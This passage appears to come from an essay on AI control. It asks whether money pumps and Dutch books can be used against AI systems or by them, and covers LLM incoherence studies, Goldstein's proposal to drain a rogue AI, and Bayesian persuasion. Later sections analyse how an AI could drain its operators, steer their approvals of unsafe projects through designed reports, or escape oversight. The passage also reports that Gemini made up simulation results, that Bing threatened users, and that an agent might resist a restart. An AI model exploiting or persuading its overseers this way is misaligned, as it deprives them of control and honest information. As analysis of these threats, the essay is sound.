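Wang and colleagues found that KataGo became harder to beat as it searched further, but neither greater ability nor training on examples of the weakness removed it. A defender of A2 could fairly reply that KataGo is a narrow program that cannot read about its own weaknesses, while a general AI system might learn of the ring trick and see at once how to avoid it. A2 still needs to specify an opponent, because an AI system may be safe from everyone it normally deals with but not from someone who can practise against a copy of it. Operators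 are usually well placed to do this, because they can run as many copies of their own system as they can afford and stop those copies from learning.

### Weaknesses that ordinary use would not reveal

Some weaknesses could lie in the way an agent makes decisions. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) defines an Achilles heel as a flaw that leads to predictably bad choices in rare situations but seldom does harm in normal use. Design or training must be able to introduce the flaw, and it must persist over time. Casper hypothesises that even a superintelligent system could have such flaws.

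One of his examples is a game against an opponent who can predict the agent's choices. The agent may take one of two boxes. The opponent has already put $3 in the box he expects the agent to leave and a $1 charge in the box he expects it to take. Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would cause. Its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. If it thinks each box equally likely to hold the $3, taking either one has an expected value of 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1. If it thinks one box is more likely to hold the $3, taking that box has an even higher expected value. So it plays, and it loses $1 every time the opponent predicts correctly. Against an opponent who guessed at random, it would gain $1 a round on average.

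Casper suggests that people might use such flaws to contain a dangerous AI, for instance by getting it to gamble away its resources. But he notes that a powerful system might not follow the rules of the game, and that offering it a reward might work just as well. A system that understood decision theory could also notice the flaw and build a successor without it, so most Achilles heels would not last by default in systems that create successors. His hypothesis is therefore more plausible for systems that cannot redesign themselves. KataGo's weakness is much like an Achilles heel, since it arose in training, survived attempts to remove it and did not affect normal games, but the fault was in how KataGo judged positions rather than in a theory of choice.

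An agent might even be exploitable because it maximises expected utility. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day of life to Pascal, and his credence that the mugger can and will deliver is one in a quadrillion. If the mugger promises 100 quadrillion happy days, the expected value of accepting is 100 days, so Pascal should hand over the wallet, and if he hesitates, the mugger can promise more.

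The mugger can exploit Pascal without being clever, even if Pascal is coherent. Pascal's loss isn't certain, because there is a tiny chance that the mugger is telling the truth. The scheme depends on Pascal's utilities having no upper limit and on his credence falling more slowly than the promises grow. If he valued no outcome at more than a million happy days, the offer would be worth at most a billionth of a day to him. He would also be safe if he found a promise ten times as large at least ten times harder to believe, as long as he would have refused the first offer. He might also reason, like Bales's wellbeing system when a fraudster asks it for £100, that the money has a better chance of doing enormous good elsewhere, but then he would still give up his wallet to someone else. None of the four axioms requires an agent to limit its utilities or to distrust larger promises more.

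## How inconsistent today's language models are, and whether people could use it

Operators can practise against copies of their own AI system. If the system's probabilities or preferences are inconsistent enough, the operators might be able to win money from it, or take resources from it if it had stopped obeying them. How realistic this is depends on how inconsistent AI systems are, and most of the evidence on that concerns language models.

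### Betting against fifteen models

The most thorough measurement is by Andrews and Sarkar, whose paper supplied the earlier example of a Dutch book on a stock. They picked 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date) from August to December 2025. For each one, they gave a model the stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "any rise" or "anything but a large fall". They asked about each event in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers, much as when different users ask related questions.

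Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the arbitrage profit, which is the most a bookmaker could be sure of gaining per dollar staked. Of the 15 models they tested, the most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with an average of 0.21 cents. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average of 19.94 cents. Making Mistral's answers coherent on a typical stock-day would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

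Even GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency was too large to be a rounding error. Rounding to four decimal places could produce a profit of at most 0.005 cents, but a bookmaker could have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least one cent per dollar on six of those.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.25. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Still, a bookmaker may be able to exploit one model much more than another with a similar Brier score.

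The 15 models included several from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families. These are newer and generally more capable than GPT-OSS-120B, but none was more coherent. This counts against a simple version of premise A2 in which coherence rises with capability. But all these figures come from one kind of forecast, and the ranking might change if someone asked the questions differently.

### What makes the answers disagree

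In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that logical links between questions were one cause of its incoherence. For example, the probability that stock A rises slightly must equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while stock B falls a lot, falls a little, rises a little or rises a lot. Adding joint questions like these to separate questions about each stock raised the profit by 0.24 cents per dollar, more than the model's average in the basic test. Some of this increase came from the links rather than the number of questions. Among sets of eight questions, those that completed such a sum produced more profit than those that did not, by about 0.1 cents for two stocks and 0.2 cents for one stock over two days.

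A bookmaker can make a model easier to exploit by adding irrelevant remarks to a question, which could raise the profit tenfold. The researchers added a short note from the person asking, and the most damaging notes expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%". Mentioning that a phone battery was at 70%, or that the person had drunk coffee that morning, also made the answers significantly less coherent. A forecaster might reasonably take someone's optimism as weak evidence, but should then raise the probability of a rise and lower that of a fall by the same amount. If a mention of 70% instead moves both probabilities from 50% to 55%, they add up to 110%.

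Useful information did not always make the model more coherent either. It became more coherent when the researchers told it how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when they told it to count the returns in each range itself and use the proportions as a starting point. A news headline about the company also made it less coherent.

Asking all 14 questions at once was by far the most effective remedy, and it nearly eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Averaging up to five answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. The model's errors were thus mostly not random, so a bookmaker could find out its prices in advance and rely on them.

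### One conversation or many

Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast in October 2026, using questions about politics, technology and other future events. They looked for probabilities that did not add up to 1, different answers about the same event under two descriptions, and narrow claims that a model rated likelier than broader ones. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. They tested three models on ten sets of questions for each fault. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and fault. When they asked the questions in one chat, the share fell to three sets in 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google.

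These models can apply the rules of probability when they can see their earlier answers, but nothing keeps their answers consistent from one conversation to the next.

The same researchers tested how models change their credences as evidence comes in. They invented classes of protein with known properties so they could calculate the correct credence after every experiment. Models that had to answer immediately soon drifted from the correct values. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. When the models could reason first, they came close to the correct answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner. A harder version required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but had no way to run a simulation, and it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it matched the ideal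 reasoner too.

The bookmaker could exploit the racegoer only because he knew in advance how she would revise her credence. An operator may be able to learn how an AI system would revise its credence by showing the evidence to a copy of the system and recording the copy's new credence. But the results suggest that an AI system with time to reason and access to a computer would leave few such errors for the operator to find.

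### Choices that go round in circles

Preferences are harder to test than probabilities because a model may choose differently each time it is asked. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that this variation is not irrational in itself. A person who slightly prefers tea to coffee may sometimes order coffee, so researchers need a standard for how much a consistent chooser's choices could vary.

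By such a standard, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models mostly transitive, with violations only in the versions tuned for conversation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports more persistent cycles. One model had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

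Chawla, Thompson and Young, who ran that study, suggest that such a model behaves like a group of voters, where each voter has a consistent ranking and one of them answers each time. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices of the seven models they studied better than a single ranking did. The model in the example, GPT-OSS 20B, needed the equivalent of about four rankings for the moral dilemmas, but Gemma 4 31B needed only one.

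Other tests show models choosing fairly consistently. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models' decisions about whether to accept contracts were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Isaiah Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at various prices. Treating the budgets as about 0.3% smaller would have been enough to remove every contradiction from its choices. People are less consistent in similar experiments. But Andrews also cites a later finding that models became much less consistent when asked to play an expert in a particular field.

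Reasoning seems to help here as well. According to Andrews, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models widely violated the four axioms of expected utility theory, but complied far better when they spent more words reasoning. Bini, Cong and colleagues found that asking models to decide rationally reduced their biases, and that more advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally but became more like people when answering questions about preferences. If that pattern continues, a trader might exploit models more easily with money pumps than with Dutch books.

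### Goldstein's argument that language models must be exploitable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that these inconsistencies can't all disappear as models improve, because of how language models produce their answers. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. It then outputs the most likely word or picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. According to Goldstein, the most likely answer to a question about value or probability need not be consistent with the most likely answers to related questions.

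Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that a model is torn between three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. The most likely answer is 30% for A and 40% for B, each with a probability of 0.4. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% for "A or B", so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and beats 70%. The model therefore answers 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B".

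Goldstein then has the model play a casino game in which it names the price at which it would equally happily buy or sell a $100 bet. It names $30, $40 and $30. The casino sells it the first two bets and buys the third from it:

| Model's bet | A is true | B is true | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "A" for $30 | +$70 | −$30 | −$30 |
| Buys "B" for $40 | −$40 | +$60 | −$40 |
| Sells "A or B" for $30 | −$70 | −$70 | +$30 |
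| Total | −$40 | −$40 | −$40 |

The model loses $40 whatever happens, or about 13 cents per dollar staked, which is within the range Andrews and Sarkar measured. A person with the same doubts would avoid this loss by averaging over the hypotheses. She would price A at 0.4 × $30 + 0.3 × $10 + 0.3 × $20 = $21, B at $25, and "A or B" at $46, the sum of the other two.

His argument about preferences works similarly. Suppose a model must choose between two of three actions at a time, and its probabilities are spread over four rankings:

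| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A is above B in the first and third rankings, which have a total probability of 0.6. (Goldstein's text gives this total as 0.8 in one place, but his table gives 0.6.) B is above C in the first two rankings, and C is above A in the last three, each with a total probability of 0.6. A model that gives the most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If it will also pay a little each time to get what it chooses, a trader can charge it for a series of swaps that leaves it where it started, as happened to the taxi passenger. The cycle arises in the same way as the one on Bales's company board, where the majority's preferences formed a cycle even though every director had a consistent ranking.

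Choosing answers at random wouldn't protect the model, because a trader who could keep asking would eventually get it to accept a trade it had refused.

### What the argument assumes

Goldstein assumes that a model's word probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning they follow from a consistent view of what the sentences mean. For example, the model should be as likely to answer "yes" to "Is A true?" as "no" to "Is A false?". Without this assumption, a model could fix its answers about A and B first and then adjust its answer about "A or B" to fit. Goldstein replies that training would discourage this because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too, so the model would become worse at predicting text.

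He also assumes that the model is uncertain enough that no hypothesis has a probability above one half. If one did, its answer would win every time and the model's answers would be coherent. The same is true of rankings. The Dutch book also requires the other hypotheses to disagree about A and about B but agree about "A or B", as they do in his table.

GPT-OSS-20B's moral choices look like a mixture of several rankings, as Goldstein would expect. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same stock forecast five times out of five for 95% of questions. If its answers had been as uncertain as those in Goldstein's first table, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, all five would have agreed only about 1.5% of the time. Its forecasts were still incoherent, so most of the incoherence seems to have come from something other than such uncertainty. The model apparently lacked both the uncertainty and the semantic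 coherence that Goldstein assumes, but a bookmaker could still have profited from its forecasts.

The weakest assumption now seems to be that the model picks the most likely answer instead of working one out. Goldstein considers a model that averages over its hypotheses internally and then becomes certain of the result, but he thinks training to predict text works against such certainty. A model that reasons in words can write out the three hypotheses, calculate that A is worth $21, and then name a price. It is still predicting the next word, but "$21" is now by far the most likely continuation because the calculation is already in the text. The protein tests show that models do this sort of calculation almost perfectly when given the probabilities, but they don't show that models can state their own doubts so precisely.

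Dragonevskiy gives a related argument that does not depend on how a model picks its answers. Suppose half the people who wrote its training texts believe a claim and half deny it. The believers write formally 60% of the time and the deniers 40%. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A bookmaker can ask formally and sell the model a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents, then ask informally and buy it back for 40 cents, gaining 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Each answer is a correct prediction about the text, since style is evidence of who is writing. But when the person asking chooses the style, it is no evidence about the claim. More data or a bigger model would not remove this inconsistency, though a different training objective could.

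Together, these arguments give good reason to expect some inconsistency in systems that only predict text. They don't show that a system built around a language model can never be coherent, because such a system can reason before answering, keep records and undergo other kinds of training.

### Training models to be coherent

If Goldstein were right that the barrier lies in the architecture, attempts to remove it by training should fail. Early repairs had mixed results. Andrews describes work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who built Dutch books and money pumps against language models and then corrected the models' outputs to reduce the problem. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its forecasts to remove the profit a bookmaker could make. This worked on the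 kinds of inconsistency they targeted but not on others, and it did not make the forecasts more accurate.

Andrews proposes adding the penalty to training. A computer can generate any number of related questions and calculate the arbitrage profit from the answers without knowing which events will happen.

Dragonevskiy tried something close to this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. During training, a simulated bookmaker placed the best possible bets on pairs of answers, and the model received a penalty equal to the bookmaker's profit. The typical profit from asking about both a claim and its negation fell to 0.003 per dollar, compared with 0.33 after ordinary training. But in half the runs, the model's answers became coherent but no longer reflected the facts. For instance, it might answer 50% to everything, or become extremely confident in answers that were consistent with each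 other but often false.

Adding a penalty for inaccurate answers to factual questions with known answers mostly solved this. Eight of ten runs were then stable, the profit on negations fell to 0.0015, and the model was as accurate as after ordinary training. The profit from asking the same question in two formats fell less, from about 0.12 to 0.04. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four still left the model answering factual questions at about chance level.

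Coherence may also improve when nobody is aiming for it. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to forecast events correctly and found that it also did better on the checks by Paleka and colleagues. Companies that sell forecasts already want accuracy, so their ordinary work will create some of the pressure towards coherence. Andrews stresses that coherence does not make a model's goals better, since a perfectly coherent model could have any goals.

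### Draining a rogue AI

Goldstein thinks that people might use money pumps to control a dangerous AI. He imagines a future, perhaps by 2040, in which language models outperform people at everything and control large resources throughout the economy. If their goals began to conflict with ours, we could offer them the same cycle of choices again and again until they had little left. He argues that, at first, the trick would work even if the models knew about it, because their answers would still follow from their word probabilities.

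This last claim seems too strong. In the casino game, the model can only respond with a price. A real system could decline to trade or ignore the message. If someone keeps offering to swap the same three things for a fee, a model trained on text about money pumps may well be most likely to refuse. Gustafsson has designed pumps that exploit agents who look ahead, but even these only work on an agent that is willing to trade.

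Goldstein concedes that a model can avoid the trap within a single conversation, where it can see what it has already agreed to. He concludes that short conversations may be safer, noting that Microsoft limited the length of chats with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after it began to threaten users. But an AI system that could hold on to resources against its operators' wishes would probably need to keep accounts, and after a few rounds these would show that it had paid several times for something it already owned. Goldstein also warns that an agent that had formed its goals during one long conversation might resist a restart, because the next conversation could produce an agent with different goals.

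Even a system willing to bet might lose money slowly. At GPT-OSS-120B's average loss of 0.2 cents per dollar bet, its opponents would have to place nearly $500 million in bets to be sure of winning $1 million, compared with about $5 million against Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks might speed up the losses, but the system could protect itself by adding a margin to its prices.

The plan also requires operators to be able to start fresh conversations with the system, keep it from comparing those conversations, and make its agreements binding on its money. Operators with that much control could probably also freeze its accounts or shut it down, which would be quicker. A money pump might still be useful to operators with only partial control, for example if thousands of copies of a model each controlled a small budget and the operators could send them messages but not revoke their access.

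The plan would work best if, for example, the wholesaler's purchasing system had to quote a price to anyone who asked and opened a new session for each supplier. But suppliers could then drain its budget as easily as the managers could. The managers would therefore have good reason to give the system a shared record across sessions and train it to be consistent, even though they could then no longer use the money pump if they lost control of the system.

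## Whether an AI could drain its operators through their inconsistent choices

The wholesaler's managers would probably fail to drain their purchasing system with a money pump, but the system might try to use one on them. Premise B1 of Argument B is that operators may have inconsistent preferences or credences, and B2 is that a more capable AI system can use such weaknesses. People in online debates about AI sometimes make the bolder claim that any agent can easily Dutch-book a less coherent one.

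Coherence protects an AI from Dutch books but doesn't help it make them against its operators, because a Dutch book depends on the victim's prices and not on the bookmaker's beliefs. A bookmaker with incoherent credences, such as 0.7 in rain tomorrow and 0.7 in no rain, could still profit from an agent that pays 51 cents for each side of a $1 bet. A coherent bookmaker who doesn't know the agent's prices can't rely on doing the same.

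The bookmaker also needs a victim who keeps trading, because someone with cyclic preferences who trades only once loses very little. How much an AI system could take from its operators therefore depends on how predictable their inconsistencies are and how soon they would stop trading.

### One lap of a money pump

Psychologists have studied one predictable inconsistency, preference reversal, for more than fifty years. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between a bet with a good chance of a modest prize and a bet with a smaller chance of a larger one, and later put a price on each. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, and may not adjust far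 enough.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview in which Lichtenstein talked a student through a money pump. Bet A gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The bets were worth about 385 and 386 points on average. The student had chosen B all three times, but he had priced A at 500, 650 and 550 points, and B at 400 each time.

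Lichtenstein sold him bet A for 550 points, let him swap it for bet B, and bought B back for 401, leaving him with neither bet and 149 fewer points. He told her he had noticed the loss "immediately" and asked how many times they were going to do this. Yet he was reluctant to change his preferences. He thought cutting his price for A to 399 would only make him "look rational", and he still wouldn't be happier playing A. His preferences stayed inconsistent, but it seems unlikely that he would have kept trading for many more rounds.

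Paying people real money does not clearly remove the inconsistency. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott paid people according to their choices, and reversals remained about as common. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined the experimental data in *Preference Reversals* and found that incentives do bring choices and prices closer together when they reward people for stating their true prices. With such incentives, stable preferences plus random error explained the results as well as any model could. If that is right, an exploiter could not count on the same person making the same mistake next time.

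### How quickly people learn

Other researchers have run money pumps that cost people money. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a 1990 experiment in which Chu and Chu made people go through with losing cycles of trades whenever their choices conflicted with the prices they had put on the bets. People quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson also carried over to hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, people learned without losing anything, from an explanation of money pumps that used made-up examples.

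Loomes and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about everyday markets, where a mistake rarely leads to an obvious loss within minutes. They write that transparent money pumps outside the laboratory are mostly confidence tricks, which people avoid with simple rules such as ignoring offers from strangers at the door. Such a rule would protect the student without making his preferences more consistent.

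Market experience reduces some inconsistencies but not others. People usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The economist John List found in 2003 that the gap was smallest among the most experienced traders at a market for sports cards. But he had found in 2002 that even professional card dealers could value a set of cards less when it contained something extra. In the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, repeated trading shrank the gap between buying and selling prices but did not reduce preference reversal.

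The gap protects people in the way a betting shop's margin protects the shop. If the student had been willing to pay only 390 points for A while still asking 400 for B, Lichtenstein would have lost 10 points on the round of trades. Ordinary trading may therefore wear away an inconsistency that protects people and leave one that exposes them. Victims of a money pump, by contrast, seem to learn to stop, so the pumps to worry about are slow ones whose victims never see the loss in one place.

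### What shoppers could lose

Grocery bills give an idea of how large a slow loss could be. Suppose a household buys three pizzas and one tub of ice cream when pizzas cost $3 and tubs $2, then buys one pizza and three tubs when pizzas cost $2 and tubs $3. It spends $11 each time, though the other basket would have cost only $9. A trader who bought each basket for $9 and sold it to the household for $11 would gain $4 in total, or about 18% of the $22 the household spent.

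In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum calculated how much money a trader could have extracted from 494 American households by exploiting inconsistencies in their supermarket purchases over two years in the early 1990s. They found inconsistent choices in 396 of the households, but the typical money pump was worth only about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month. Even this may be too high, because the researchers could not see every discount coupon, and errors in the recorded prices could have produced all of the apparent inconsistency.

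### Competition among traders

Whether anyone can collect such sums depends on the market. The economist David Laibson gives the example of someone who believes eating an apple will save her life and would pay $10 million for one (Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*). Her mistake costs her nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. If she believes only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, her mistake may cost her a great deal.

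Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a similar result for Dutch books. In a competitive market, nobody makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. This holds whatever people believe about their own future behaviour, as long as the value they place on one day's consumption does not depend on what they consume on other days.

Laibson's slides include a three-day example, restated here in grams of chocolate. A man is due to receive 300 grams today, 200 tomorrow and 100 the day after. His utility for each day is the logarithm of the amount he eats, so each extra gram matters less. Today he gives each later day half the weight of today, so he would like to split the chocolate for the two later days equally between them. He expects to feel the same way tomorrow, but by then he will give the third day only half the weight of the second.

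| | A single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300, 200, 100 | 300, 200, 100 |
| After the first day's trade | 291, 146, 146 | 300, 150, 150 |
| After the second day's trade | 291, 184, 92 | 300, 200, 100 |

A single trader makes offers that are only just good enough for the man to accept. In the first swap, the man evens out his chocolate across the two later days and the trader keeps 17 grams. In the second, he moves some back to the second day and the trader keeps another 16. The man ends up with less chocolate on every day. When traders compete, one who tries to keep 17 grams will lose the man's custom to another who keeps 10, and so on until no trader keeps anything. The man still changes his mind, but he swaps gram for gram and ends up with the same amount on each day as he had at the start.

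He could also protect himself by foreseeing his change of mind, and then even a single trader could take nothing from him. Foresight matters more when trading is costly. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that Dutch books are plausible under those conditions only against people who misjudge their own future behaviour. According to Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a market also protects people whose tastes change if they would consume the same amounts whether or not they foresaw the change, and behave as if their tastes had always been fixed.

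Competition does not prevent every bad outcome. Laibson shows that if the man had started with 250, 200 and 150 grams, competitive trading would have taken him to 300, 200 and 100. He would still have 600 grams in total, so this is not a Dutch book, but by his preferences on each of the three days, he would have been better off without the market.

Hidden fees can survive competition too. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, and half its customers pay $90 in fees they did not expect. The fees bring in an average of $45 per customer, so competition pushes the price of an account down to $55. A careful customer pays that $55 and avoids the fees with perhaps $10 worth of trouble, for a total of $65. A rival that charges $100 with no hidden fees gains nothing by warning people, since anyone who understands the warning does better to keep the $55 account and avoid the fees.

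### One AI supplier or many

By the same reasoning, a firm that buys from many competing AI systems has some protection against money pumps, because a system that exploited the firm's inconsistencies would lose business to one that offered better terms. A firm that depends on a single AI supplier lacks this protection, like the man with one trader.

The number of suppliers may be a poor guide to which case applies. Ten companies running copies of one model might make the same offers, and systems that agreed on prices would act as a single trader. Competition also protects operators only if they see the competing offers. The wholesaler buys from hundreds of suppliers, but if its managers hear only about the offers that the purchasing system passes on, competition among the suppliers does not protect them from the system.

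### What a more capable AI adds

A capable system could search for inconsistencies much faster than a person. The supermarket study divided two years of purchases into 26 four-week periods, which gave each household about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four steps. Extending the search from the 325 two-step cycles to all 95,225 cycles of up to four steps revealed only one more inconsistent household and barely changed the size of the typical loss. For these shoppers, at least, simple checks found nearly everyone a bookmaker could exploit.

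Knowing what people would pay seems a more important advantage. A stranger has to guess, while an AI assistant that does someone's shopping can learn it from her past choices. It could then direct its offers at the people most likely to accept them, as companies already do. In the supermarket data, older, poorer and less educated households made the costlier mistakes, and Laibson cites a finding by Ru and Schoar that American card issuers send less educated people offers with low introductory rates and high late fees.

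*Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on an agent with cyclic preferences who looks ahead, because the exploiter persists. A human trader might give up after a few refusals, but an AI system doesn't get tired and could repeat an offer every day for years. The customer can still stop the offers by blocking the sender.

The forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests that money pumps are rare because each trade brings in too little to be worth the trouble. That explanation is weaker for a system that can deal with a million households at once. At $12.80 a month from each, it could collect about $154 million a year, and no single household would have much reason to investigate. This is close to the maximum, because the system would have to stand between the households and the shops for all their food, with no rival offering them a better deal.

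Institutions may be easier to money-pump than individuals because nobody in them sees every trade. Suppose one department of a large company sells its used laptops for $300 each while another buys the same model second-hand for $400. An AI system that dealt with both could make $100 on each laptop until an auditor compared the accounts. Each manager's preferences might be consistent, as they were on Bales's board even though its majority votes formed a cycle. A system that drafted such a board's proposals might get it to change plans repeatedly and pay advisers each time, though a rule against reopening decisions would stop this.

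### Losing money and losing control

If the wholesaler spent $50 million a year on stock and was as exploitable as the typical inconsistent household, the system could take about $3 million a year. That might ruin the firm, but it would also show up as unusually high costs, and the managers could respond by getting quotes from elsewhere, capping the system's spending or switching it off. If they noticed too late and the firm went bankrupt, the liquidators could switch the system off.

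Such losses support premise B3 only if they turn into power that the operators cannot take back. The system might use the money to rent computers beyond the managers' reach, or the firm might become too poor to pay the people who check the system's work. But a system that can keep and spend money against its operators' wishes has already escaped part of their control, and the money pump does not explain how it escaped. The managers could also lose control without losing any money. If the system bought stock at excellent prices every year, they would have little reason to keep their own buyers or to ask who else held the passwords.

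## How a consistent operator can still be steered or outbargained

Suppose the wholesaler's managers remove every inconsistency from their credences and preferences. Nobody can then make a Dutch book against them. But the purchasing system still knows more than they do about the firm's stock and chooses what to tell them. Premise B1 allows for this because it also covers operators who are merely less well informed than the AI system they run.

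### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether one person can change the decision of another who reasons perfectly and knows the first is trying to influence her. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to carry out before a judge decides the case. The example also applies to an AI system that wants its operator to approve a project.

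Suppose the AI and the operator both give the project a 0.3 chance of being safe, and the operator approves it if her credence that it is safe is at least 0.5. With no further information, she rejects it. If the AI arranged a test that always revealed the truth, she would approve 30% of the time. The AI can get approval more often by committing to a less informative test, whose report is always favourable when the project is safe and favourable with probability 3/7 when it is not. Over 100 such projects, the average results are as follows.

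| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | 30 | 0 |
| Unsafe projects | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Half the favourable reports are about safe projects, so a favourable report raises the operator's credence to exactly 0.5 and she approves. (The model assumes that she approves when she is indifferent. If she didn't, the AI could use a probability slightly below 3/7.) The approval rate rises from 0 to 60%, even though she knows that 70% of the projects are unsafe and that the AI designed the report to win approvals.

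By her own standards, the reports leave her no worse off. If she ignored them and rejected every project, she would be right about the 70 unsafe ones. By following them, she is also right about 70 projects, 30 safe and 40 unsafe. More generally, a report can't lower the expected utility of someone who interprets it correctly, because she could always ignore it. But a fully informative test would have let her decide all 100 cases correctly, and the AI has kept that benefit from her while getting 30 unsafe projects approved.

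### The limit on persuasion

There is a limit to how far the AI can push this. The operator's credences after the report, averaged over the reports she might receive, must equal the credence she started with. Call her starting credence p, the credence she needs for approval t, and the probability of approval F. Her credence is at least t whenever she approves and at least 0 otherwise, so the average is at least F × t. Therefore:

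F ≤ p / t

In the example, the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. (If p is already at least t, she approves without any report.) Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would gain the AI more, so greater intelligence does not raise the limit. A more demanding operator does better. If approving an unsafe project would be so harmful that she needs a credence of 0.9 to approve, the AI can win approval at most a third of the time, and at most one unsafe project in 21 can get a favourable report.

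The limit applies to each decision separately, which matters for premise B3. Suppose the AI needs only one unsafe project to be approved, and it proposes ten unrelated projects like the one above. Each has a 30% chance of being both unsafe and approved, so the chance that at least one unsafe project is approved is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

The limit also assumes the operator knows how the AI decides what to report. If she thinks it reports favourably only on safe projects, but it reports favourably on all 100, she will approve them all, even if her credences are coherent.

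### Whether the AI could commit to a report

The 60% figure depends on the AI reporting as it promised. If it could find out whether the project was safe and then write whatever it liked, it would always write a favourable report. The operator would expect this, ignore the report and reject every project.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such commitments are common. American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, medical journals expect researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and customers can see for themselves how a trial version of a program performs. The sender can withhold results, as long as it can't fake them and the receiver knows which test it ran. An AI system comes closest to such a commitment when it proposes a test and its operators carry it out, for example by suggesting which of the wholesaler's invoices an auditor should sample.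 The operators can defend against this by choosing the test themselves.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses reports that are only partly trustworthy. In its central example, a bank sometimes follows its official reporting rule and sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader wants, and readers can't tell which. Suppose the AI can likewise rewrite one report in five to make it favourable. The official test then has to be stricter, passing 2/7 of unsafe projects instead of 3/7. Counting the rewritten reports, 3/7 of unsafe projects still get a favourable report, so the operator still approves 60% of the time. But if the AI can rewrite more than 3/7 of the reports, even a perfectly truthful test can't raise her credence to 0.5, and approval drops to zero. So an AI that wants approvals may have a reason to help its operators protect the reports from tampering, including tampering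 by the AI itself.

Researchers have begun to put language models in the sender's role. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) builds a benchmark from the theory. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the model explains during the conversation how its evidence relates to the truth, instead of committing to a rule beforehand. This explanation helps only if the listener has some reason to believe it.

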